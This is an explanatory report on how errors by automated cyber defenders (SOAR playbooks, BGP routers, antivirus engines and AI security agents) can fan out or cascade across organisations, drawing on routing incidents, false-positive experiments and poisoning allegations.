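# Automated cyber defenders and the risk of cascades across organisations

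## What automated defenders are and when their errors can multiply

An automated defender is software that takes a protective action, such as blocking an address or disconnecting a computer, without a person approving each case. Examples include email filters that refuse messages and antivirus programs that isolate suspicious files. Many of these programs act partly on what other organisations report. A company that blocks an address may also report it to a shared list, and other companies may then block it too. If the first company made a mistake, the others repeat it, and some may also report the address. A cascade is a chain like this, in which one system's response causes harmful responses in others. An attacker could also try to start one on purpose by planting a false entry in a shared source of warnings, a technique called poisoning.

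Organisations accept the risk mainly to respond faster, because attackers automate too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from Australia's cyber security agency and its foreign partners, covers two kinds of platform that are often used together. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers activity logs from firewalls, computers and applications, compares them with a baseline of normal business, and raises an alert when activity departs from it. Most also take in threat intelligence, meaning outside information about current attacks. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform then acts on the alert by following a playbook, a set of instructions that staff wrote in advance for that kind of event. It may quarantine a machine, block network traffic or revoke a user's credentials.

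Suppose an employee logs in at three in the morning from a hotel abroad, and the hotel's IP address is listed in a threat feed. The playbook cuts off the account because the hour and place are unusual and the address is on the feed. If the employee was only travelling, this is a false positive, meaning something harmless was judged to be malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and disrupt the service it was protecting. It considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. The damage can spread to other companies when they use the feed that contributed to the error, or when the playbook sends out a report of its own.

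### Routes, lists and agents

The internet consists of independent networks, which belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others. An automated report on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, counted 79,532 of them on 17 October 2026. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which internet addresses it can reach. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the procedure in *BGP in 2025* (2026). When a router receives a path to a block of addresses, it compares it with the paths it already has from other neighbours. If the new path is better, the router stores it and announces it onward, with itself as the next stop. When a neighbour withdraws a path that the router was using, the router looks for a stored alternative and announces that. If it has none, it passes the withdrawal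 on. BGP is not a security product, but its routers act on their neighbours' messages without anyone approving each one, and news of a fault can travel a long way. APNIC notes that if many networks became unstable at once, BGP would do nothing to limit the instability and could well make it worse.

A blocklist is a shared list of addresses, domains or files that its users refuse. Email has used them longest. The first public list to work through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, appeared in 1997, and Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, knew of more than 700. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's address on the list. If the address is listed, the server may refuse the message or count the listing as one factor in a score. The list's operator only publishes an opinion,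 and Lewis and Sergeant insist that responsibility for the decision stays with the administrators who choose to follow it. Many administrators do follow the same list, and a wrong entry takes effect on all their servers.

AI agents are the newest of the three. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, adds that such systems operate without continuous human intervention. Unlike a playbook, whose steps are fixed beforehand, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sort alerts, fetch more logs when an alert looks serious, and begin containment in near real time. Companies already sell such agents. One product contains high-confidence threats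 to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). The six agencies, however, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, partly because one agent may accept another's false output as true and build on it.

### Three patterns of spread

An error can reach many organisations without a cascade. If the operator of a popular blocklist adds an address by mistake, every mail server that follows the list may refuse mail from that address within the hour. This is fan-out, in which one faulty source reaches many recipients at once and the error does not spread further between them. The harm can be enormous, but the number of recipients limits it, and correcting the source removes the cause.

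In a self-amplifying cascade, each harmful response causes, on average, more than one further harmful response, so the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of organisations. Suppose a company wrongly blocks a supplier and reports it. Two other companies believe the report, block the supplier and issue their own reports, each of which convinces two more companies. Withdrawing the first report no longer helps much, because by then most of the companies are acting on later reports.

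A fault may also stay small but persist. Suppose two blocklists copy from each other. One lists an address on good evidence, and the other copies the entry. The owner then cleans up the infected computer, but each list renews its entry because the other still has it, so the address stays blocked with no current evidence against it. A fault that continues after its original trigger has gone is self-sustaining. A test for growth would miss this one because nothing in it grows.

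These patterns can combine, since a fan-out may start many cascades at once and a cascade may leave self-sustaining faults behind. But they require different evidence. To show that one machine passed its error to another, investigators have to find the step at which a recipient's response misled someone new. The number of failed machines does not show this, even if it reaches a million.

Computer scientists have studied self-sustaining faults as "metastable failures". The term comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which drew on years of running large computing systems. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how these failures unfold. A stable system drifts, often as its load rises, into a vulnerable state in which it still works normally. A trigger then pushes it into a failed state, and a feedback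 loop keeps it there after the trigger has passed. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause. Many triggers can start the same loop, so removing one prevents little.

The standard example is the retry storm. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send it 30 new requests per step and resend any unanswered request every four steps. The backlog clears after a mild surge in demand but never clears after a more severe one. Even when new demand has fallen back to 30, the server is still using its capacity to answer repeats of requests it has already served. Either of two modest changes fixes the problem in the simulation: clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can answer original requests before repeats.

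Farahbakhsh and colleagues add to the earlier work by explaining where the loop comes from. Each part of the system, left alone, tends to return to normal. It is sensible for a client to retry and for a server to answer whatever arrives, but the loop forms when one part's attempt to recover disturbs the other. The result can take forms other than overload. In an incident they examined at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Their version of the idea is the most relevant to automated defenders, for which blocking a suspicious neighbour is also sensible locally.

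Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures in public incident reports, and attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures. The name is recent, but control engineers and health care researchers have long known about problems of this kind, as the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) pointed out in a review of the original paper. The computing cases mostly concern systems under one company's control. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that engineers there often end a metastable failure by restarting the system or cutting off communication, but nobody can do this for thousands of separate organisations.

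### A simple model of growth

A branching process is a simple mathematical model of self-amplifying cascades. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses this model to describe how one power outage leads to others, based on the average number of further outages that each one causes.

The same can be done for defenders. Let each harmful response reach k other organisations, and let each of those respond harmfully with probability q. Then one harmful response causes, on average,

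R = k × q

further ones. Those cause R² between them, the next round brings R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total, counting the first response, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the expected size of each round exceeds the last, and the sum has no limit until few organisations remain to be affected. With k = 20 the model gives:

| q | R | Expected harmful responses in all |
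|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | about 1.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | growth until few organisations remain |

These numbers are illustrative and come from no real network, but the sharp dependence of the total on q near the threshold does carry over. Doubling q from 0.02 to 0.04 triples the expected total, and at q = 0.049, where R is 0.98, the total is 50. An organisation that became slightly more credulous would notice very little change in its own error rate.

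The formula also shows how fan-out and cascades combine. If a faulty list misleads 1,000 organisations at the outset, the expected total is 1,000/(1 − R), or 5,000 when R is 0.8. The cascade would cause four fifths of the harm, even though each step would, on average, affect fewer organisations than the last.

Even above the threshold, most chains may die out early. With k = 20 and q = 0.06, about two in three do so because the first few recipients happen not to accept the warning. The rest grow very large. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) reports the same split for this type of model when the average is above 1, with cascades tending to be either small or huge and few in between. A history without large cascades is therefore weak evidence of safety. With these values, three false alarms in a row would die out about 30 per cent of the time, even though a fourth could reach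 nearly everyone.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that every response reaches new organisations, but recipients overlap, so a real cascade would run out of new victims sooner. It also ignores how long each round takes. A chain with week-long rounds can have the same R as one with one-second rounds, but only the slower chain gives people time to step in. The model omits human intervention, although an engineer who phones a few colleagues can lower q quickly. It also treats each recipient's judgement as independent. If twenty organisations run the same product, q might average 0.02 because one false warning in fifty fools all twenty at once, which is much more dangerous than each being fooled independently at the same rate. The model counts each organisation only once, so it doesn't cover the two blocklists that keep renewing each other's entries.

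The three remedies that engineers most often propose each aim to reduce either k or q. Damping, which network operators have tried on unstable routes, aims to reduce k. A defender that slows or pauses its signals when they repeat quickly reaches fewer organisations before somebody corrects the mistake. Quorum aims to reduce q by making a recipient wait until a set number of separate sources agree, so that it does not act on a single false warning. Provenance, a checkable record of who issued a warning and what evidence it rests on, also aims to reduce q, because the recipient can discard a warning that has no evidence or merely repeats another.

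## How protective responses spread faults through internet routing

Routers have acted on one another's messages since the first BGP specification appeared in 1989, and network operators have published detailed accounts of the failures that followed. In several of these failures, much of the harm came from routers protectively disconnecting a neighbour that had stopped sending messages or had sent a damaged one. A router that did this lost every route it had learned from that neighbour, including the valid ones. If such disconnections cause more disconnections, a fault can grow into a cascade. At least one cascade of this kind in internet routing is well described, but the recent large incidents mostly worked differently.

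### Route flap storms in the 1990s

The best and oldest evidence of a self-amplifying cascade in routing comes from *Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1998). The study recorded BGP messages for nine months at five public exchange points in the United States, where many networks connect to pass traffic to one another. The routing table then held about 45,000 blocks of addresses, most of which should have changed only occasionally, but core routers exchanged three to six million updates a day, an average of about 125 for each block. On one day the recording equipment failed after logging 30 million updates in six hours.

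Labovitz and colleagues concluded that 99 per cent of this information was redundant, meaning that it reflected no real change in the network. One provider announced 259 address blocks in a day but sent 2.4 million withdrawals. These figures are out of date, because router makers changed their software in response. *Origins of Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1999) found that the volume of updates had fallen about tenfold. Most of the redundant messages had probably done little harm, because routers discarded them quickly, but in the 1998 experiments 300 a second were enough to crash a widely used high-end router.

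The more serious danger was the "route flap storm". A route flaps when it is withdrawn and announced again, or changes in some other way. Neighbouring routers send each other short keep-alive messages to show that they are still working, and a router with too many updates to process may send these late. Its neighbours then treat it as failed, choose other paths and announce the change to all their own neighbours, which gives those routers more updates to process. When the overloaded router recovers, it reconnects and sends out large parts of its routing table again, adding more work. Some of the other routers then overload too. Labovitz and colleagues reported that several such storms in the previous year had caused extended outages for several million customers.

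This is self-amplification in the strict sense, because each disconnection creates load that can cause more disconnections. Each router's rule is still sensible, because a neighbour that stops responding has usually failed. Backbone routers at exchange points commonly had thirty or more neighbours outside their own network. If each failed router burdened thirty others, R would exceed 1 if more than one in thirty of them failed as a result. This is a rough guide, because routers under the same load tend to fail together.

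Labovitz and colleagues reproduced the first step in a laboratory, where moderate route changes delayed keep-alives until other routers marked the sender as unreachable. They also found that instability rose and fell with internet traffic over the day and the week, as it would if congestion were delaying keep-alives. For the later steps, they relied on operators' experience and did not follow a particular storm from router to router. As a fairly simple remedy, newer routers gave BGP messages priority, so that keep-alives got through under heavy load and fewer neighbours marked a busy router as unreachable.

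### How one damaged message disconnected about 100 networks

BGP routers exchange routes over standing connections called sessions. Each message names one or more blocks of addresses and carries attributes, which describe the route. A router that does not recognise an optional attribute can often pass it on unread. This lets engineers introduce new features without upgrading every router on the path, but it also means a damaged attribute can travel far before it reaches a router that tries to read it.

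That happened at about 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025. The engineer benjojo (2025), in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability*, reconstructed the event from an archive of routing messages. The attribute normally helps steer traffic inside a single network and should not have reached the wider internet. It was also corrupt, containing only zeros. The damaged messages concerned routes from several networks, so benjojo suspects that a carrier on their common path added the attribute. Someone there may have configured an external session as an internal one.

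Routers handled the fault differently depending on their software. Many, including suitably configured Cisco and Nokia models, filtered it out and kept running. Exchange points commonly run route servers, which relay each member's routes to the others, and many of these ran software that did not support the attribute and passed it along. Juniper routers kept their own sessions up but forwarded the damaged message. Arista routers closed the session on which the message arrived. Many large carriers use Juniper equipment, so a network with Arista routers could lose its connection to the rest of the internet.

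The outages probably lasted up to ten minutes, by benjojo's estimate, and affected about 100 networks. benjojo arrived at this count indirectly, by looking for networks whose routes changed unusually often for their size just after the first damaged message. Operators' logs support the timing. When Simon (2025), in *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, asked other operators about the event, one replied that 11 of the 12 carrier sessions at its two Virginia sites had failed, with errors from 07:01 to 07:08. The sessions were with three carriers. Using several carriers normally protects a network if one fails, but here they delivered the same message.

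During the incident, the rate of messages reaching benjojo's collection system rose from the usual 20,000 to 30,000 a second to well over 150,000. This figure counts all routing messages, and most of the extra ones need not have been damaged, so the rise alone does not establish a cascade. When a session closes, the router has to replace or withdraw every route it learned through that session, and its neighbours may then try several alternative paths before settling on one. Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues (2001) found in *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* that this process could take tens of minutes. A few hundred closed sessions could therefore produce an enormous number of valid updates.

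Neither benjojo nor the operators who replied to Simon describe closed sessions causing more closed sessions, which self-amplification would require. The damaged message spread through routers that kept working, and those that disconnected did not pass it on. The event was a fan-out, although the fault travelled through a chain of relays instead of from one central list. Its size depended on how many vulnerable routers the message could reach.

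Juniper's error-tolerance setting is still worrying because it protected the router that used it but let that router forward the faulty message, as benjojo put it, "likely towards your customers". One operator in Simon's discussion had this setting on in its Juniper routers and saw no sessions reset, but one of its customers, which used Arista equipment, lost sessions with two carriers. An organisation that ignored a doubtful security warning but still relayed it to its partners would create a similar problem.

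### Similar failures in June 2023 and October 2025

On 2 June 2023 some Juniper routers disconnected over an obsolete attribute in routes from Brazil. In *Unknown Attribute 28*, Aben (2023), a data scientist at RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry, thinks that the attribute was probably not damaged and that the routers wrongly flagged it as corrupt. If so, a check meant to protect the routers produced a false positive. Aben found 417 messages with the attribute over three hours. They reached 66 of the 609 networks that supplied data. One large content delivery company told Aben that the event was "very visible on our end", but Aben saw no unusual traffic patterns elsewhere.

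Sessions in that incident closed repeatedly. APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) explains why this can happen. When two routers reconnect, the sender transmits its routes again, including the one that made the session close, so it closes again. Unlike a retry storm, which sustains itself, this cycle ends when someone removes that route.

The same thing happened on 7 October 2025 with an attribute designed as a safeguard. It marks routes so that networks can detect route leaks, in which a route spreads to networks that should not carry it. Hoyos (2025) asked fellow members of the Midwest Internet Cooperative Exchange, an internet exchange point, why sessions with its two route servers had dropped. Their logs showed an attribute with an apparent length of 1,024 bytes. Qrator's *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* describes the same fault in the same attribute, which should be 4 bytes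 long, and traces the fault to a software error that made routers misread the length.

Qrator, a network security company, found that some routers closed the session, some forwarded the damaged route unchanged and others repaired the length field. Some probably also discarded the route, but outside observers cannot see this because a discarded route is not passed on. Incident data may therefore undercount the routers that handled the fault well. At the Midwest exchange, members could compare their own logs. Cisco routers dropped only the damaged route and kept their sessions up. Many Juniper routers reset their sessions, including some whose operators had turned on the error-tolerance setting.

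Sessions began to return after Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, filtered the route. Members of the exchange saw the problem at least twice more that month, each time with a different block of addresses. Filtering one route had done little to prevent a recurrence, just as removing one trigger does little to prevent metastable failures.

All three attribute incidents were fan-outs with a common cause, since routers with the same software tended to fail together. Testing had not settled which software was safe. APNIC reports that after the 2023 incident an engineer tried all 256 possible attribute codes on several makes of router and observed no errors on Arista's, but in May 2025 it was Arista routers that disconnected.

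### What RFC 7606 changed

The routers that disconnected were following an old rule. The original BGP specification required a router to close the session whenever it found an error in a message, and later versions kept the requirement. RFC 7606, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, relaxed it. In that document, Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, set out four possible responses to a damaged message, here ordered from the mildest to the most drastic:

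| Response | What the router does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the attribute | Deletes the damaged attribute and processes the rest | One detail that has no effect on the choice of route |
| Treat as withdrawn | Removes the routes named in the message | Those routes only |
| Disable one address type | Ignores later routes of that type, such as IPv6 routes, on that session | Further routes of that type |
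| Reset the session | Disconnects from the neighbour | Every route from that neighbour |

Routers should now use one of the two mildest responses for most damaged attributes. Chen and colleagues wanted to preserve the valid routes that a reset throws away. They also pointed out that the neighbour that sent the update may not be at fault, because it may have passed on an attribute it did not recognise. Other routers may have copied the update many times before any router checks it, so one faulty update can close many sessions.

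A router cannot safely ignore the damaged message. BGP neighbours send only changes, so an ignored update could leave an old and invalid route in use. Treating the routes as withdrawn avoids this but may make some destinations unreachable. If routers inside one network disagree about a route, traffic may circle between them or be lost. Chen and colleagues expected this to be rare and considered it less harmful than resetting sessions.

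Some errors still force a stronger response. If a router cannot read the addresses in a damaged message, it cannot identify which routes to remove. In *NLRI Error handling*, Decraene and Scudder (2025) proposed placing a second, simpler list of the addresses at the start of the message so that the router could still withdraw the routes. Route signing, which verifies who may announce an address, would not solve this problem because a legitimate sender can produce a damaged message.

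The October 2025 logs are direct evidence that the milder response works. At one exchange, routers that received the same damaged route from the same servers lost either a single route or the whole session, depending on how their software handled it. The standard was ten years old by then, but APNIC notes that nobody enforces BGP standards or tests every product against them, and that operators often discover a faulty implementation only when it fails.

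Under RFC 7606, a damaged message can still reach as many routers as before, but each router's reaction is much less disruptive. Security products could copy this approach fairly easily. If a company received one malformed or doubtful warning from a partner, it could set that warning aside and keep using the rest of the partner's feed.

### The CenturyLink outage

On 30 August 2020, a filtering rule disabled much of the network of CenturyLink, one of the world's largest internet carriers. *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* (Medina and Kesavan, 2020) includes the company's explanation to its customers. A customer had asked CenturyLink to block traffic from one address. Someone entered the rule with wildcards, which match any value, instead of limiting it to that address, and filters that should have caught the mistake failed. CenturyLink distributed the rule through Flowspec, an extension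 of BGP that sends firewall rules to routers across a network almost instantly. The routers applied the rule without anyone checking it on each router.

A flowspec rule at CenturyLink cut the BGP sessions that had delivered it. In a public statement reproduced in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020), CenturyLink blamed an "offending flowspec announcement" for preventing BGP from establishing across the network. Qrator's measurements show that CenturyLink's main network announced 13,478 blocks of addresses at 09:56 UTC and only 1,691 at 10:11.

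Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, began to see connection errors at 10:03. *August 30th 2020*, by its chief executive, Prince (2020), reports that BGP updates across the internet, normally 1.5 to 2 megabytes per 15 minutes, rose to more than 26 megabytes and stayed high throughout the outage. Cloudflare also measured a 3.5 per cent fall in global traffic. At about 13:00 another large carrier, NTT, began to route around CenturyLink, and an hour later CenturyLink asked the carrier Telia to disconnect from it. Prince dates the end of the problem to about 14:30, while Medina and Kesavan put full recovery at about 15:30.

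Prince was puzzled that the flood of updates kept coming, because a rule that blocked BGP should have caused one burst and then quiet. He offered a repeating loop as "one possible explanation". If the faulty rule came near the end of a long list of updates, each router would work through the list, apply the rule and lose its BGP sessions, which would also remove the rule. The router would then reconnect, receive the list again and reach the same rule. Updates might also pile up from one cycle to the next until the routers ran short of memory and processing power.

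This loop remains Cloudflare's hypothesis. Medina and Kesavan describe the same loop and saw CenturyLink's routes change at regular intervals during the outage, which fits the hypothesis well. CenturyLink confirmed publicly that the rule blocked BGP but did not describe repeated cycles. It said service returned as it rolled out a configuration change to block the rule.

If the loop did occur, it was probably not self-sustaining, because the faulty rule kept arriving until CenturyLink blocked it. The initial failure spread from one source within a single company. Overload may then have made recovery harder, and Medina and Kesavan suggest that CenturyLink asked Telia to disconnect so that CenturyLink would have fewer updates to process. In the route flap storms of the 1990s, disconnecting a busy router had created more work for others. This disconnection could relieve the load because people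 arranged it and left it in place until CenturyLink asked to reconnect.

The harm reached other organisations. Customers noticed the fault and withdrew their routes, the usual corrective step, but CenturyLink's routers kept announcing those routes, and some traffic continued to flow into a network that could not deliver it. Nothing in these accounts, however, shows that the extra updates caused other carriers' routers to fail one after another. Prince attributes nearly all of the 3.5 per cent fall in traffic to the outage of CenturyLink's own internet service in the United States.

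An exchange can sustain itself without a faulty rule arriving repeatedly. In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, found that some servers can exchange error messages endlessly.

Cloudflare's response to the CenturyLink outage shows that automatic protection can also contain a fault. Within seconds its systems began moving traffic to other carriers, and by 10:11 they had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two networks connected. Errors halved at once and then fell to about a quarter of their peak. Before moving traffic, the systems checked the other carriers' spare capacity to avoid overloading them and spreading the failure. Prince says this is why the change was not immediate everywhere. Cloudflare did not test what would have happened without the check, but the risk is similar to that in a route flap storm, where routers that avoid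 one failed neighbour add to the work of the rest. Rerouting could not fix many of the remaining errors, because some websites were connected to the internet only through CenturyLink.

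## How antivirus products copy one another's mistakes

An antivirus company that copies a rival's verdict publishes it as its own, whereas the routers in the routing incidents only relayed a damaged message. As a result, anyone who counts verdicts sees two companies agree, although only one may have examined the file.

Much of this copying happens through VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines (the scanning software inside each company's product) and lists their verdicts. If an engine misses a file that others detect, VirusTotal may send the file to the company behind it. Suppose one company flags a harmless file as malicious, and a second company receives the file this way. The second company's laboratory already has tens of thousands of other files to process that day, so it adds a detection based on the first verdict without analysing the file. The next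 scan shows two detections, which gives a third company more reason to follow than the second had, even though nobody has learned anything new about the file.

Companies also had a commercial reason to copy. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes how magazines ranked products by scanning hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could check only some of these by hand, so they classified the rest partly by what other scanners had detected. A product that ignored a harmless file could therefore lose marks because its competitors had wrongly flagged the file.

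### The tests by Kaspersky and Dr.Web

A German computer magazine ran the first public experiment in 2009. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file.

Kaspersky repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were detecting the ten files that Kaspersky had flagged. Kaspersky accepted that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious features in files an engine has never seen. It also admitted that other scanners' verdicts had sometimes influenced it too.

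The ten files without a false detection were a sensible control. If other engines had flagged them just as often, heuristics would have been a likelier explanation than copying. But Kaspersky's post gives no figure for them, so it is hard to tell how many of the other detections were copies.

ESET, a competitor that was not among the 14, objected on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that several of the companies had detected only one or two of the files. At least one had merely labelled them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. ESET also argued that a VirusTotal report shows detections at a single moment, so it may include one that a company adopted provisionally and later removed after manual analysis. But ESET agreed that if companies added detections without checking the files, a false positive could spread through the industry very quickly.

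The two companies soon published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, signed by Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET. They agreed that false positives could pass from one company to another and that this seriously skewed product comparisons. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operator had never recommended it as a substitute for checking samples. They wanted testers to use smaller sets of properly verified files. The statement did not resolve the disagreement over the experiment's details, and "up to 14" is best read as a maximum for the number of companies that copied.

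Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test that avoided one weakness of Kaspersky's. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them immediately. A week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them.

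Seven products made the original error in this test without a planted verdict, so the error was genuine. The increase over the following week fits copying well, but it also fits several companies updating similar heuristics. The only public account is Sharov's recollection more than three years after the test, and it does not give the total number of products. Sharov concluded more firmly that many products were "just following others" and that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled this way.

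### The allegation of sabotage

In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious claim from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, who alleged that the company had secretly caused false positives in competitors' products for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his company's work. The company denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform as malicious.

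Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Sharov doubted the allegation, even though Dr.Web was Kaspersky's main Russian competitor. But there is good evidence that the attacks happened, because executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters about attempts to induce false positives before they were asked about Kaspersky.

In March 2013 many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's research on malicious software, took about six hours to find the cause. His team eventually discovered thousands of files that somebody had prepared to provoke similar mistakes. AVG received waves of such files about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. Batchelder said the industry was vulnerable to this poisoning because its systems were "based on trust".

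It is less clear how far any one of these errors spread between companies. The former employees said that Microsoft was an attractive target because many smaller companies followed its detections, but Reuters did not trace the printer error from Microsoft to anyone else. Security executives told Reuters that companies caught many such incidents after they had affected only a few customers. By 2015 the executives considered false positives a much smaller problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

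### A year of daily scans

The experiments used a handful of files, but *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half had at least one malicious verdict that day. The researchers had every file rescanned daily for 396 days, except for 18 days lost to technical problems, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

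The verdicts were unstable. Engines changed them about 2.6 million times, and more than two thirds of these changes were part of reversals in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. About 67 per cent of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15 per cent, the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive days.

To find engines that behaved alike, Zhu and colleagues split each engine's verdicts on a file into weeks. For each week they recorded how often the verdict changed in each direction and how long it stayed the same, and then they compared these records for every pair of engines. With a strict cut-off, 16 engines fell into five groups:

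| Engines with nearly identical verdicts | Connection between them |
|---|---|
| BitDefender, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, MicroWorld-eScan, ESET-NOD32 | Separate brands, some of which share technology |
| Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Cyren | Two are McAfee products; Microsoft and Cyren are separate companies |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016 |
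| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Same company |

Within the first group, an average pair of engines had almost the same history of verdicts on 98 per cent of the files. Licensing probably explains much of this. *MalDICT* (2023), which introduced a collection of malware datasets, identified 11 products that used BitDefender's engine to some degree. If that engine makes a mistake, the products that license it may make the same mistake at the same moment without copying one another's verdicts. The shared engine would be a common cause of failure, as the identical router software was in the attribute incidents.

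An engine that copies another should change its verdict later, so Zhu and colleagues looked for engines that changed their verdicts soon after others did. If engine A changed its verdict on a file and engine B made the same change within the next seven days, they counted one case of A influencing B. They then divided the number of these cases by the total number of changes A made. If A made 100 changes and B followed 30 of them, A's influence on B was 0.3. A second measure counted cases where B adopted a verdict that A had already held steadily for a week.

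By the first measure, many other engines easily influenced AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit, but no single engine strongly influenced all the rest. The second measure showed only weak influence, which was somewhat stronger when a verdict changed from harmless to malicious. So an engine's recent change of verdict predicted what other engines would do better than a verdict it had held for some time.

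Zhu and colleagues cautioned that this does not prove copying. Two engines may rely on the same outside blocklist, with one taking longer to react. Both companies may also analyse the file properly, with one finishing a few days after the other. The measure can also mislead because an engine that changes its verdicts constantly will often follow another by chance. AegisLab made the most changes, about 359,000, and F-Secure came second with about 298,000, so part of their apparent tendency to follow other engines may be due to chance.

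The patterns also depended on the kind of file. In a shorter check on 2,071 Android apps, ESET's engine was no longer in the BitDefender group. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit had seemed to follow other engines on Windows programs but appeared to lead them on Android apps, so if they habitually copied other engines, they did not do so for every file.

### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

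Researchers who use VirusTotal usually call a file malicious once a chosen number of antivirus engines have flagged it. Of the 93 academic papers whose method Zhu and colleagues could classify, 50 required only one engine. Under that rule, 41.6 per cent of the files in the year-long study would have been labelled malicious on some days and harmless on others. Requiring two engines cut this to 3.1 per cent. The figure stayed below 10 per cent for every threshold from two to 31, and rose to 30.2 per cent at 40.

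This is a large improvement in stability for one extra vote, but a group of engines can be consistently wrong. To test accuracy, the researchers used 236 programs that they knew to be harmless. The engines made almost no mistakes on the 156 programs left in ordinary form. The other 80 had obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read. Malware authors obfuscate their code to avoid detection, but legitimate companies also do it to make their products harder to copy. About three quarters of the engines wrongly flagged at least one of the obfuscated programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 per cent of them.

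The likely explanation is that many engines treat obfuscation itself as a warning sign, so they can agree on the same wrong answer without having seen one another's verdicts. For obfuscated files, the researchers had to require detections from 45 to 55 engines to ensure that at least 95 per cent of the files they flagged were malicious, and even then they found only about half of the malware. This also weakens the simplest reading of the Kaspersky and Dr.Web tests, that engines copied one another, because it shows how readily harmless but unusual files can attract many detections. But it does not easily explain why detections increased over the following days, unless the engines were also changing their heuristics.

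### Larger and later studies

A single day's sample of Windows programs is small for a service that receives more than a million files daily. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) returned to the subject on a much larger scale in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, had already analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to look for links between engines.

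Joyce and colleagues calculated how often each pair of 93 antivirus engines agreed and tried to reproduce the results with a small number of simple patterns. Each pattern gives every engine a weight, and the predicted agreement between two engines is the product of their weights. They took these patterns to represent direct links such as copying, licensing or common ownership. Sixteen patterns accounted for about 61 per cent of the agreement. They concluded that direct links explain less of the agreement than the industry had believed and that something more complicated explains the rest.

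Engines also agree when they independently reach the right answer, so the 61 per cent is not an estimate of copying. Each file had only one report, so the data cannot show which engine reached its verdict first. Before 2009, several separate patterns accounted for about half of the explained agreement, but by 2014 a single pattern covering most of the industry had almost replaced them. Joyce and colleagues suggest that information sharing had become nearly universal. The executives who spoke to Reuters said that, in those same years, companies were becoming more sceptical of one another's verdicts. Both could be true if companies exchanged more information but checked it more carefully.

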